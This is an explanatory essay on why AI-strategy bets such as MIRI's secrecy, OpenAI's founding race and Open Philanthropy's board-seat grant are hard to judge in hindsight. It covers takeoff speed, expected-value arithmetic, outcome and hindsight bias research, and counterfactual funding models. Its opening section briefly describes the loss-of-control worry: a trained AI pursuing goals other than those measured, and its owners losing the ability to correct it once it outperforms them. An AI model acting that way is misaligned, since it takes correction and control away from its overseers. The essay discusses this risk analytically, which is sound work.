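# Why AI strategy bets such as secrecy, racing and insider positions are hard to judge in hindsight

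## The bets, and what it means to judge one

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with systems that nobody has built yet: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which would do that work far better than anyone. People who fear such systems have had to act before the systems exist. Some have kept their research secret. Others founded companies to build powerful AI ahead of rivals they trusted less, or took jobs, board seats and funding roles inside such companies, hoping to steer them. They staked money, careers and reputations on guesses about how AI would develop. People who agree about the danger often still disagree about whether these decisions were wise.

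The danger they have in mind is mainly loss of control. Engineers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it out. Training adjusts the system until it performs well on some measure, but a system can do that while aiming at something else. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) compared this with evolution, which favoured whatever spread human genes and yet produced a species that invented birth control. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. A system's owners can notice the mismatch and retrain the system while it is weak, but they may no longer be able to once it outperforms them at most things.

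### Takeoff speed

The owners' time to notice would depend on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow or gradual one lasts years.

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that AI could speed up AI research. Only some thousands of people work on the most advanced systems. If AI could do their work, a company could run many copies at once, the equivalent of millions more researchers, and these would help build successors that did the research even better. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warns that this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή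 «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper also acknowledges that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent the loop.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure takeoff, and the choice of measure matters for any later verdict. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the definition used by Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. (Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.) Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published a definition based on how long AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to being able to automate all of them. Tom Davidson estimates that this will take about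 three years, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

A takeoff lasting Davidson's four years would be slow in calendar time, but it could still be fast on Christiano's definition if businesses adopted the weaker systems too slowly for output to double before the strong ones arrived. So two people who agree on the history can mean different things by "takeoff turned out to be slow." World output has never doubled in four years, so Christiano's test has no result yet.

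### Three kinds of bet

People who expect a slow takeoff think that weaker systems will give some warning by causing smaller accidents first, that governments will have time to react, and that several companies will probably have systems of similar strength. People who expect a fast takeoff can't count on most of this. They think the outcome depends mainly on who has the leading system when the takeoff starts, and on what that group and everyone else know by then, so anything done beforehand to influence either looks unusually valuable.

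The secrecy bet is to withhold research or capabilities in the belief that publishing them would speed up dangerous AI. MIRI made this bet in November 2018, when Soares announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it expressly decided to release them. The link with takeoff speed is plainest in an email that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sent to Elon Musk and others on 2 January 2016. The email came to light in a lawsuit and is collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Responding to an essay against open AI research, Sutskever argued that if a "hard takeoff" (a fast one) occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open", a line that OpenAI (2024)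 later published itself.

The case for openness, in the same collection, depends heavily on the first condition. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, argued in a draft reply to a journalist's question that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. That hope is sensible if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff the first bad actor to start may soon be more capable than all the others.

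The racing bet is to build powerful AI early, or first, in the belief that this is safer than leaving it to others. Sam Altman proposed one to Musk on 25 May 2015, writing that humanity could almost certainly not stop itself from developing AI and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI launched that December, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, the success of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was probably one of the major reasons. Altman's message rests on inevitability and does not mention takeoff speed. But a fast takeoff makes coming first matter much more, because a modest lead could become a decisive one, which GovAI lists among the gravest risks. Racing has also been defended with the compute overhang argument, which directly concerns takeoff speed. It holds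 that building powerful AI early, while computing power is scarce, leaves less of that power available to produce a sudden jump later.

The insider bet is to work at, fund or govern an AI company in order to make it safer from within. Open Philanthropy made this bet in March 2017 with a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat for the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its published reasons concern how soon powerful AI might arrive more than how fast it would then improve. The foundation thought that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence on events than any organisation working only on risk. A fast takeoff strengthens this case, because decisions that must be made within a few months will be made by people who are already insiders.

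### Prudent, beneficial, worth repeating

Arguments about these bets tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the bet was prudent, meaning a good decision given what the decider knew or could have known at the time. The second is whether it did more good than harm, which depends partly on luck and requires a comparison with a world in which nobody made the bet. The third is whether people should make the same bet again, which depends on the evidence and alternatives available now.

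The answers can differ. Suppose that MIRI's silence deprived other researchers of useful ideas and prevented no harm. The policy would then have done more harm than good, but it might still have been the right decision in 2018. Someone could accept both points and still advise against repeating it. Soares gave one reason. He thought the danger of feeding capabilities research mattered less if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence other people's. MIRI had deliberately left outreach to others for a period, but it turned to policy and outreach with its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. This change is weak evidence about whether the older strategy was prudent, because AI progressed rapidly in the roughly five years between the two decisions.

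People are still deciding whether to repeat the insider bet. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was leaving the foundation for an AI company, where he would help design the character of its model Claude. He also gave his views on safety-minded people who take such jobs. People facing the same choice today want to know what they can learn from the earlier bets. Grading Karnofsky's reasoning in 2017 and tallying what the grant caused would both help, but neither would answer that question.

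### A test of prudence

For a bet against a rare disaster, prudence has a simple arithmetic. Let the bet cost C. Let L be the loss that a fast takeoff would bring if nobody made the bet, p the probability of a fast takeoff, and e the probability that the bet, once made, averts the loss. The loss arises only in a fast takeoff, so the bet saves L with probability p × e, and the rule is to take it if

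p × e × L > C.

Take p = 0.1, e = 0.2, L = 1,000 and C = 10, in any unit that makes the costs comparable. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, which is twice the cost, so the bet is prudent. Here is how it would go in a hundred worlds that match those probabilities:

| What happens | Worlds in 100 | Loss without the bet | Loss with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fast takeoff | 90 | 0 | 10 |
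| Fast takeoff, the bet fails | 8 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Fast takeoff, the bet works | 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Average over all 100 | | 100 | 90 |

The bet lowers the average loss from 100 to 90, but in 98 worlds out of 100 it averts nothing. In 90 of those worlds, an observer sees money spent on a danger that never came, and in the other 8 the danger came but the bet didn't help. A critic who judged the bet by its results would therefore condemn a sound decision almost every time.

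Open Philanthropy gave this kind of reason for the size of its grant to OpenAI, saying it would invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It put no number on the chance or the impact. This omission matters because the rule can be used to excuse nearly anything if L is large enough and nobody has to state p and e.

With the other figures fixed, the bet in the example breaks even at p = 0.05. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 4% should decline, because the expected gain is 8, less than the 10 needed to break even, and someone who puts it at 6% should accept. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and at that probability the expected gain would be about 67. That takeoff was always more likely to be slow is therefore a poor argument against a bettor,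 who could have agreed and still been right to accept.

The more damaging objection concerns C, which must include the harm a bet does in worlds where it was not needed. That harm may be large for racing and insider bets, since a new or well-funded AI company can hasten the technology its backers fear. If the bet in the example also does harm h whenever takeoff is slow, its average C rises from 10 to 10 + 0.9h. The bet then fails the test once h exceeds about 11, which is little more than a hundredth of L, so a small error about side effects can change whether the bet is prudent.

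Someone who picks a probability carelessly has not been prudent, even if they then calculate the expected value correctly, because the standard includes what they could have known. The economist Robin Hanson was already arguing for a gradual takeoff in 2008, so OpenAI's founders could have considered his argument in 2015. Christiano's post on takeoff speeds appeared in 2018, so the founders can't be faulted for not considering it in 2015.

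### Where the dispute stands

The critics, many of whom share the worry about AI, argue that the bets were foreseeable mistakes. They say the movement meant to advance safety faster than capabilities but ended up helping to found, fund and staff the companies that pushed capabilities forward. They think the bettors were wrong to treat a dangerous outcome as so certain that contributing to it hardly mattered, and that an ordinary rule against building what one fears would have worked better than clever reasoning. In terms of the test, they think the bettors left most of the harm out of C.

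Defenders say the bets were reasonable under uncertainty. They argue that capabilities were always going to be easier to advance than safety, and that once people took AGI seriously, some would race to build it whatever those worried about it did. They also say that nobody has shown a better option was available, and that a company whose leaders fear AI does safety work that another company in its place might not have done.

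Others think it is too early to judge the bets, because the takeoff that all three depended on has not happened and no one knows how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI. This is a strong argument about whether the bets did more good than harm, but a much weaker one about whether they were prudent, since prudence by definition can be judged without knowing the outcome. When MIRI turned to secrecy, Axios interviewed Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. He said the step was useful if only because it "generates data" about its consequences, though that data has proved hard to interpret.

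Everyone judging these bets today knows what happened afterwards, and that knowledge affects their sense of what a reasonable p was in 2015 or 2018. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a bet, so every claim about what it achieved rests on a guess about what others would have done in its place. A bet that worked may have left no visible evidence, since the harm it averted never occurred, and the documents that might show this often remain closed, deliberately so in the case of secrecy. The reasons a founder or funder gives today for an old decision may also differ from the ones that moved them at the time, and the test has to use the p, e, L and C they had then.

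## How knowing the result distorts the verdict

Almost eleven years have passed since OpenAI's launch without a fast takeoff, and knowing this can lead someone judging the AI bets into two errors. The first is outcome bias, which means rating a decision higher or lower because of how it turned out, although the result is no evidence of what the decider knew. A judge with this bias can estimate the odds correctly and still think worse of a bet because it failed. The second is hindsight bias, which means believing after an event that it was more predictable than it was. This leads the judge to get the odds wrong and then blame the bettor for missing what now seems to have been obvious.

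### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 University of Pennsylvania students to rate a list of medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and the instructions reminded them to rate the quality of the thinking. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

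That gap of 0.90 comes from one pair of cases. Across all seven pairs that differed only in the result, the average gap was 0.70. The gap may have been smaller because every student saw both endings, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of the pairs, the success higher in 44%, and the failure higher in only 9%.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count in their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the results, yet each of them had rated successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

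The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story revealed, but that can't be the whole explanation. Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have extra knowledge. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

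The medical result came from only twenty students, a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online and showed each of them only one ending. They report the size of the effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Dividing that difference of 1.36 by the spread of about 1.25 gives a d of about 1.1. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77. If the ratings followed bell curves, a d of 1.1 would mean that, about 78% of the time, a random person who had read about the success would rate the decision higher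 than a random person who had read about the death.

The replication used a single story, and no group rated the decision without hearing a result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. The finding most relevant to AI, that results sway even people who think results shouldn't count, rests on only 44 participants. Their effect size was d = 0.64, with a plausible range from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought the result should count, and the whole sample's average rating of its relevance was above 4 on a five-point scale. Those who thought it should count were applying a standard they openly held. Some of the people who condemn the AI bets probably hold it too, and they would need an argument about what makes a decision good before a warning about bias could persuade them.

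Outcome bias would nearly always hurt the backers of a bet against a rare disaster. The bet in the earlier table averted nothing in 98 worlds out of 100. The heart operation, by contrast, goes well 92% of the time, so its physician usually benefits from the bias.

### Misremembered odds

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 paper that reported the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible endings. Twenty students who read only the account gave a British victory a 33.8% chance. Another twenty, whose account ended with a sentence saying that the British had won, put the chance at 57.2% in the light of the account. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different events. Students told that an ending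 had happened gave it a higher estimate in all 24, whether the ending was true or false, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported ending also affected which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

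Knowing the result can easily distort how people read old arguments about AI. Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known defender of the fast view. After years of gradual progress, Hanson's half of the debate reads like a warning that OpenAI's founders ignored. If AI had leapt past human ability in 2020, Yudkowsky's half would read that way now. A critic can't use later events to decide how much weight Hanson's argument deserved in 2015.

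The evidence for hindsight bias in this kind of experiment is more mixed than the evidence for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect (d = 0.60), and the other two count as failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons. All these studies use short stories about unfamiliar events. People who argue about AI strategy lived through the events, and many have a stake in the verdict, so the size of the effect among them is unknown.

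A rough calculation shows when hindsight bias could change the verdict on a bet. In Fischhoff's data, telling people how an event ended multiplied the odds they gave that ending by about 2 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. Suppose a bet passes the p × e × L test only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 5%, and someone would honestly have put that chance at 8% in 2015. The odds of a gradual course were then 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. If hindsight doubles them to 23 to 1, the same person now recalls the chance of a fast takeoff as about 4%, and a sound bet looks like a mistake. With the smallest multiplier, 1.2, the recalled chance is 6.8% and the bet still passes. Fischhoff found smaller multipliers for endings that people already considered likely, so 1.2 is probably the better guide here. Hindsight bias of that size could reverse only verdicts that were already close. Someone who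 gave a fast takeoff one chance in three in 2015 would still recall a chance far above 5%.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accepted that a result can sometimes help in judging a decision. They divided the relevant information into three classes. Actor Information is what only the decider knew at the time, Joint Information is what the decider knew then and the judge knows now, and Judge Information is what only the judge knows, which usually includes the result. If everything relevant to the decision is Joint Information, the result adds nothing about the decision's quality. But if the decider knew things that the judge doesn't, the result is evidence about those things.

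Suppose careful physicians lose 8% of the patients they send for an operation, and careless ones, who choose their patients badly, lose 16%. A judge who knows nothing else about a physician, and thinks the two types are equally common, learns that the patient died. Because a death is twice as likely with a careless physician, the judge should raise the chance of carelessness from 50% to about 67%. If the patient had survived, the judge should have lowered it only to about 48%. A judge who can see from the full medical file how the physician chose the patient should ignore the result either way.

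Psychologists have argued over how far this excuses people who judge by results. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when the practice is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias at all. Lipshitz replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic form of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning that if bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must come from a bad decision. Though the inference is invalid in strict logic, the probabilistic form can be sound, as the physicians show, provided that the judge lacks the file and treats the result as evidence, not proof.

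Results are also fair evidence when similar decisions repeat, because they reveal something about the odds. Baron and Hershey tested whether people use this evidence properly. They asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing a deck of cards on behalf of both of them, with each getting $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black, and the mystery deck had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student picks the mystery deck, loses, switches to the ordinary deck and loses again. The switch is sensible, since a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones. In another version, the student picks the mystery deck, wins, switches anyway and wins again, although switching makes less sense after a win. After the two losses, 12 of 29 participants became less willing to let the student choose for them and 3 became more willing. After the two wins,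 13 of 29 became more willing and 1 became less willing. They treated the draws as evidence about the chooser and mostly overlooked what the first draw revealed about the deck.

A decade of gradual AI progress should affect how likely people think a fast takeoff is when they decide whether to bet on one now, but it doesn't change how reasonable the estimates made in 2015 were, given what people knew then.

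The AI bets involve both Joint and Actor Information. Soares published his reasons for secrecy, and anyone can now read the emails in which Sutskever and Altman set out theirs. To the extent that these documents contain the real reasoning, a critic can assess the arguments without relying on the result. Other reasoning stayed private. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who worked on AI safety at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI, describes a long document that Dario Amodei, later head of Anthropic, wrote at OpenAI around 2018 and never released. In it, Amodei argued for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, roughly the idea that huge amounts of computing power would do more for AI than clever new methods. Someone who hasn't seen the document may fairly treat the later success of large models as a sign that Amodei had good grounds. But Ngo adds that Amodei, and Jan Leike, who argued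 for similar views at DeepMind, expected AGI to exist by now, so the verdict on their forecasts depends on whether a judge scores the direction or the date.

Some criticism of these bets doesn't depend on how they turned out. Ngo discusses researchers who defended speeding up language models by arguing that they were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. He accepts that this may have been good reasoning beforehand, but thinks it much more likely that people were rationalizing what they already wanted to do. His evidence is that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic scaled up language models and then added RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning in which people's ratings of a model's answers supply the reward. A defender could reply that learning from people's ratings is much tamer than the kind of reinforcement learning these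 researchers feared. Either way, an observer could have pointed out the inconsistency while the work was going on.

### What one quiet decade is worth

Unlike the card game, the takeoff will happen at most once. A Bayes factor can still measure the evidence from its absence so far. It is the number of times more probable an observation is on one view than on the other, so a factor near 1 gives little reason to prefer either view.

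Suppose that in 2015 a critic put the chance of a sudden jump in AI by now at 5%, while a defender of the fast-takeoff bets put it at 30%. No jump has come. The critic gave that result a probability of 0.95 and the defender gave it 0.70, so the Bayes factor is

0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36

in the critic's favour. Someone who found the two equally credible at the start should now give the critic 58% and the defender 42%. That is a small gain from more than ten years of waiting. A jump would have been far more informative, favouring the defender by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 to 1.

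Ten independent trials of the same kind, with no jump in any of them, would give a factor of 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21. The critic's share would rise from 50% to 95%. Insurers have this kind of record when they price fire cover, but nobody has one for takeoffs. Treating each quiet year as a separate trial doesn't help, because the critic's 5% and the defender's 30% already cover the whole period. Spread evenly over ten years, the evidence gives a factor of about 1.03 a year, which multiplies back to 1.36.

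The results of smaller, repeated forecasts, such as whether each new model will be a modest improvement on the last, favour the gradualists more clearly. But they are weak evidence about takeoff, because in the usual fast-takeoff argument the jump comes when AI takes over AI research, and modest steps before then are compatible with both views.

The quiet decade counts more against a bettor who was more confident that a jump would come early. The table compares four bettors with one critic, who put the chance of a jump by now at 5%.

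| Bettor's chance of a jump by now | Probability given to what happened | Bayes factor for the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9.5 |

A bettor who was nearly certain of a fast takeoff within the decade has lost a good deal of credibility, while one who was just as certain of it but didn't expect it before 2040 has lost almost none. So it matters what each person forecast and for when, which many of the best-known statements in favour of the bets don't specify. In his 2016 email, for example, Sutskever described what would follow from a hard takeoff but gave no probability or date for one.

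A poor forecast doesn't by itself make a bet imprudent. If a reasonable person in 2015 would have put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10%, someone who believed it was 90% was badly overconfident, but a bet that made sense at 5% or more was still worth making. The overconfidence would matter if it led the bettor to stake too much or to ignore harms that a less confident person would have taken seriously.

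Racing bets are even harder to score, because people who raced to use up a compute overhang hoped to bring about a quiet decade of gradual progress. If the defender thought racing had a one in five chance of preventing the jump, the expected chance of a jump falls from 30% to 24%, and the Bayes factor falls from 1.36 to 1.25. Gradual progress therefore counts against these bettors even less than it counts against those who only expected a jump and prepared for it, though it doesn't show that racing worked.

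### The result is not in

The discussion so far has assumed that events up to now have favored the gradual view. Ngo makes this claim strongly, writing that Christiano "has been vindicated" in arguing for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted.

This is reasonable as a claim about the approach to human-level AI. AI systems have improved over many years, in public, with several companies close behind one another. That fits Christiano's expectations better than the idea that one project will suddenly leave everyone else behind. But a slow approach doesn't show how long the takeoff itself will last, and Christiano's test, based on world output, has no result yet.

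Ngo's own essay contains the strongest reason for caution. He reports that many people in AI safety, including Tom Davidson, Ryan Greenblatt and Christiano, now take seriously the idea of an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress runs away without more computing hardware. So Christiano, the leading gradualist, whom Ngo considers vindicated, thinks the last stage might be very fast. This is compatible with gradualism, since world output could double over four years before a runaway phase began. Ngo's report is second-hand, though, and refers to Christiano's non-public talks and writing. People can also take the idea seriously without thinking it likely, and Ngo himself doesn't expect such a singularity.

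GovAI's September 2026 paper comes from researchers who have voiced the same worry in public. Their warnings are predictions and could be wrong about the next few years, just as Amodei and Leike were wrong about the last few. But the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008 is still open among people who know the field well, so a critic can't treat it as settled when judging the bets.

The verdict on a strategy bet depends on when someone judges it. In a podcast introduction, Wiblin (2026) describes how short forecasts for transformative AI spread through the field in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, forecasts lengthened until people expected a longer wait than they had before those models appeared. These forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive rather than how fast a takeoff would be, but people's views on each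 question influence their views on the other. Someone who judged the bets of 2015 in the spring of 2025 would probably have been kinder to them than someone who judged them that December, even though the founders' reasoning and the evidence they had in 2015 were the same.

New evidence can also change the score for good reasons. Suppose the critic had also forecast a 1% chance of a jump next year in particular, and the defender 6%. If the jump came then, the evidence would favour the defender by 6 to 1, instead of the critic by 1.36 to 1 as it does now. The 6 to 1 figure already allows for the quiet years before the jump. If next year passed quietly, the critic's lead would grow slightly, to about 1.5 to 1 (0.94 against 0.64).

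People who underestimate how uncertain the past was are likely to be overconfident about the future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which nothing about the past seems surprising and the future is full of surprises. A critic who believes that gradual progress was inevitable has little reason to prepare for anything else, and will pay less attention to signs that AI research is speeding up than someone who remembers gradual progress as one of several possibilities.

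The verdict on racing could change the most. While progress stays gradual, people who raced to use up the compute overhang can say that avoiding a jump was their goal. Ngo argues that if a software-only singularity is close, work done for this reason has been "directly pulling us towards" it, because the runaway phase wouldn't have to wait for more hardware and the early start would only have brought it nearer. The gradual progress that the racers cited in their favor would then be evidence that they did harm.

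## What would have happened otherwise

Whether a bet did good or harm depends on what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. The people behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, for example, have said what they think would have happened without it.

### What the foundation hoped to buy

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. The foundation responded with a larger proposal of $10 million a year in general support for three years, plus a partnership that it expected to provide most of the benefit. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for basic research, analysis of future policy problems, and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). The foundation also hoped the partnership would make safety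 work more respectable among AI researchers and improve its own understanding of the field.

It also set out questions for judging the partnership. One was whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Another, to be answered before any renewal, was whether OpenAI looked like a positive force for reducing risk or the foundation's involvement was helping it become one. These were sensible questions, but nobody could answer them by looking at OpenAI alone. If the company hired more safety researchers after Karnofsky joined the board, it might have hired them anyway.

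In its published case for the grant, the foundation listed what it hoped to gain but never discussed whether its money might speed up the technology it feared. This gap was visible without hindsight, since critics of the grant were already raising the worry in 2017. That risk belongs in C, the cost side of the test of prudence, even if the right estimate was close to zero.

Karnofsky defended the decision years later in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company he guessed would exist in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. His defence of OpenAI assumes that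 another company would have done similar things with less concern for safety. If no such company would have appeared for another five years, OpenAI looks much worse, because the alternative was five years of slower progress.

The fullest account of what would have happened without the grant comes from Dustin Moskovitz, the donor whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Replying to a question about the board seat on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he gave "effectively 0% of the probability mass to OpenAI not starting up" without the grant. He had reviewed some of the communications from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He also thought the other early funders might have promised more.

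The 0% is easy to accept, because OpenAI had launched in December 2015, more than a year before the grant. How fast it would have grown is still disputed. Moskovitz hoped that the foundation had slowed things down by taking part, and doubted that it had sped them up. This is possible, since a company with money in the bank can put off commercial deals that would push it to move faster. But the account rests on old messages and the memories of the people who made the grant. Karnofsky was also unusually close to OpenAI. As the foundation disclosed at the time, he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to the foundation, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

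Moskovitz was more cautious about what the board seat achieved. He said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to establish how much difference a director makes. Directors often influence decisions before a vote, when managers drop proposals they expect someone to oppose, and outsiders can't tell those proposals from ones that nobody wanted. Moskovitz added that young companies commonly give major backers a seat. Without Karnofsky, the chair might have gone to another donor, so the value of his seat is the difference between what he did with it and what that donor would have done. Karnofsky left the board when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic, so he had no vote when the directors dismissed Altman in 2023.

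### Thirty draws from an urn

Another participant in the same forum thread disputed the claim that the money hardly mattered. He argued that frontier machine learning research is unpredictable, and that a laboratory that has to stop after a failed experiment may miss the success that would have attracted its next investor. Microsoft might not have put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 if OpenAI had run out of money before producing something impressive.

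He illustrated the point with an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a very impressive model. After n draws, the chance of at least one winner is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A grant of $30 million buys 30 more draws, but they matter only if the first n all failed, so the grant raises the chance of success by

0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 0.26 × 0.99ⁿ.

If the grant is the only money, it raises the chance from zero to 26%. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant raises the chance from 63.4% to 72.9%. If OpenAI could already afford 500, the grant adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

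The model can also include the board seat. Suppose a winning ball leads to a fixed amount of harm, and a safety-minded director reduces this harm by a fraction f. The grant does more good than harm if the reduction outweighs the harm from the added chance of a winner. The last column gives the f at which the two balance.

| Draws OpenAI could already afford | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Reduction in harm needed to break even |
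|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 55.2% | 28% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 72.9% | 13% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

A director who made OpenAI 5% less dangerous would have justified the grant only in the last row. Whether the grant was worthwhile therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have spent, and the available evidence doesn't settle that. The foundation wrote in 2017 that OpenAI had significant other revenue and that it was comfortable with the share it was providing. OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, which would put it well beyond the last row. But OpenAI couldn't spend that money until the backers paid it, and Musk, one of the most important, left in February 2018.

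The 1% chance per draw is as uncertain as the number of draws. If the chance were only 0.1%, the grant would add about 1.8 percentage points with 500 existing draws, roughly ten times as much as at 1%. The gain shrinks if other donors would have replaced part of the money. If they had supplied $20 million of the $30 million, a laboratory with 100 draws would have had 120 without the grant and 130 with it, and the gain would have been 2.9 points instead of 9.5.

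A former board member of Vicarious, another AI company, called the urn a bad analogy. He had seen investors there put in money because they liked the story and some smaller results, without waiting for a breakthrough. If he's right, OpenAI could have raised another $30 million on modest progress, and the grant's effect falls towards zero. His experience is evidence, but it comes from a company that survived to raise its next round, so it leaves out companies that ran out of money first.

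The money may also have mattered less than the people who joined OpenAI after the grant. In another discussion, a defender of the grant said its main downside was that it served as an endorsement, which encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI. He guessed that people with such motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, a far larger effect than he would attribute to $30 million. He still thought their presence was probably good on balance, because of their safety work and influence, and he didn't think the grant caused most of the hiring.

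### Did safety researchers hasten ChatGPT?

The best-known example is RLHF. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the main researchers developing RLHF included Christiano, Amodei, Leike and Geoffrey Irving, who all worked on AI safety. They started with simple behaviours in toy environments and moved on to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Christiano, Irving and Leike justified the work as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check directly.

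A second line of work also led to ChatGPT. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, worked on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined the company in 2021, recalls Schulman arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined the project. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, a researcher who was on the team around then later described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. Ngo calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, since it drew many billions of dollars into the field.

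Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI could have used only supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate good dialogues that people have written. Companies with no interest in safety could easily have used that simpler method, so on his view the safety researchers brought the boom forward very little.

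Ngo replies with a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. If RLHF can make up for a model being more than a hundred times smaller, it's hard to call it a minor refinement.

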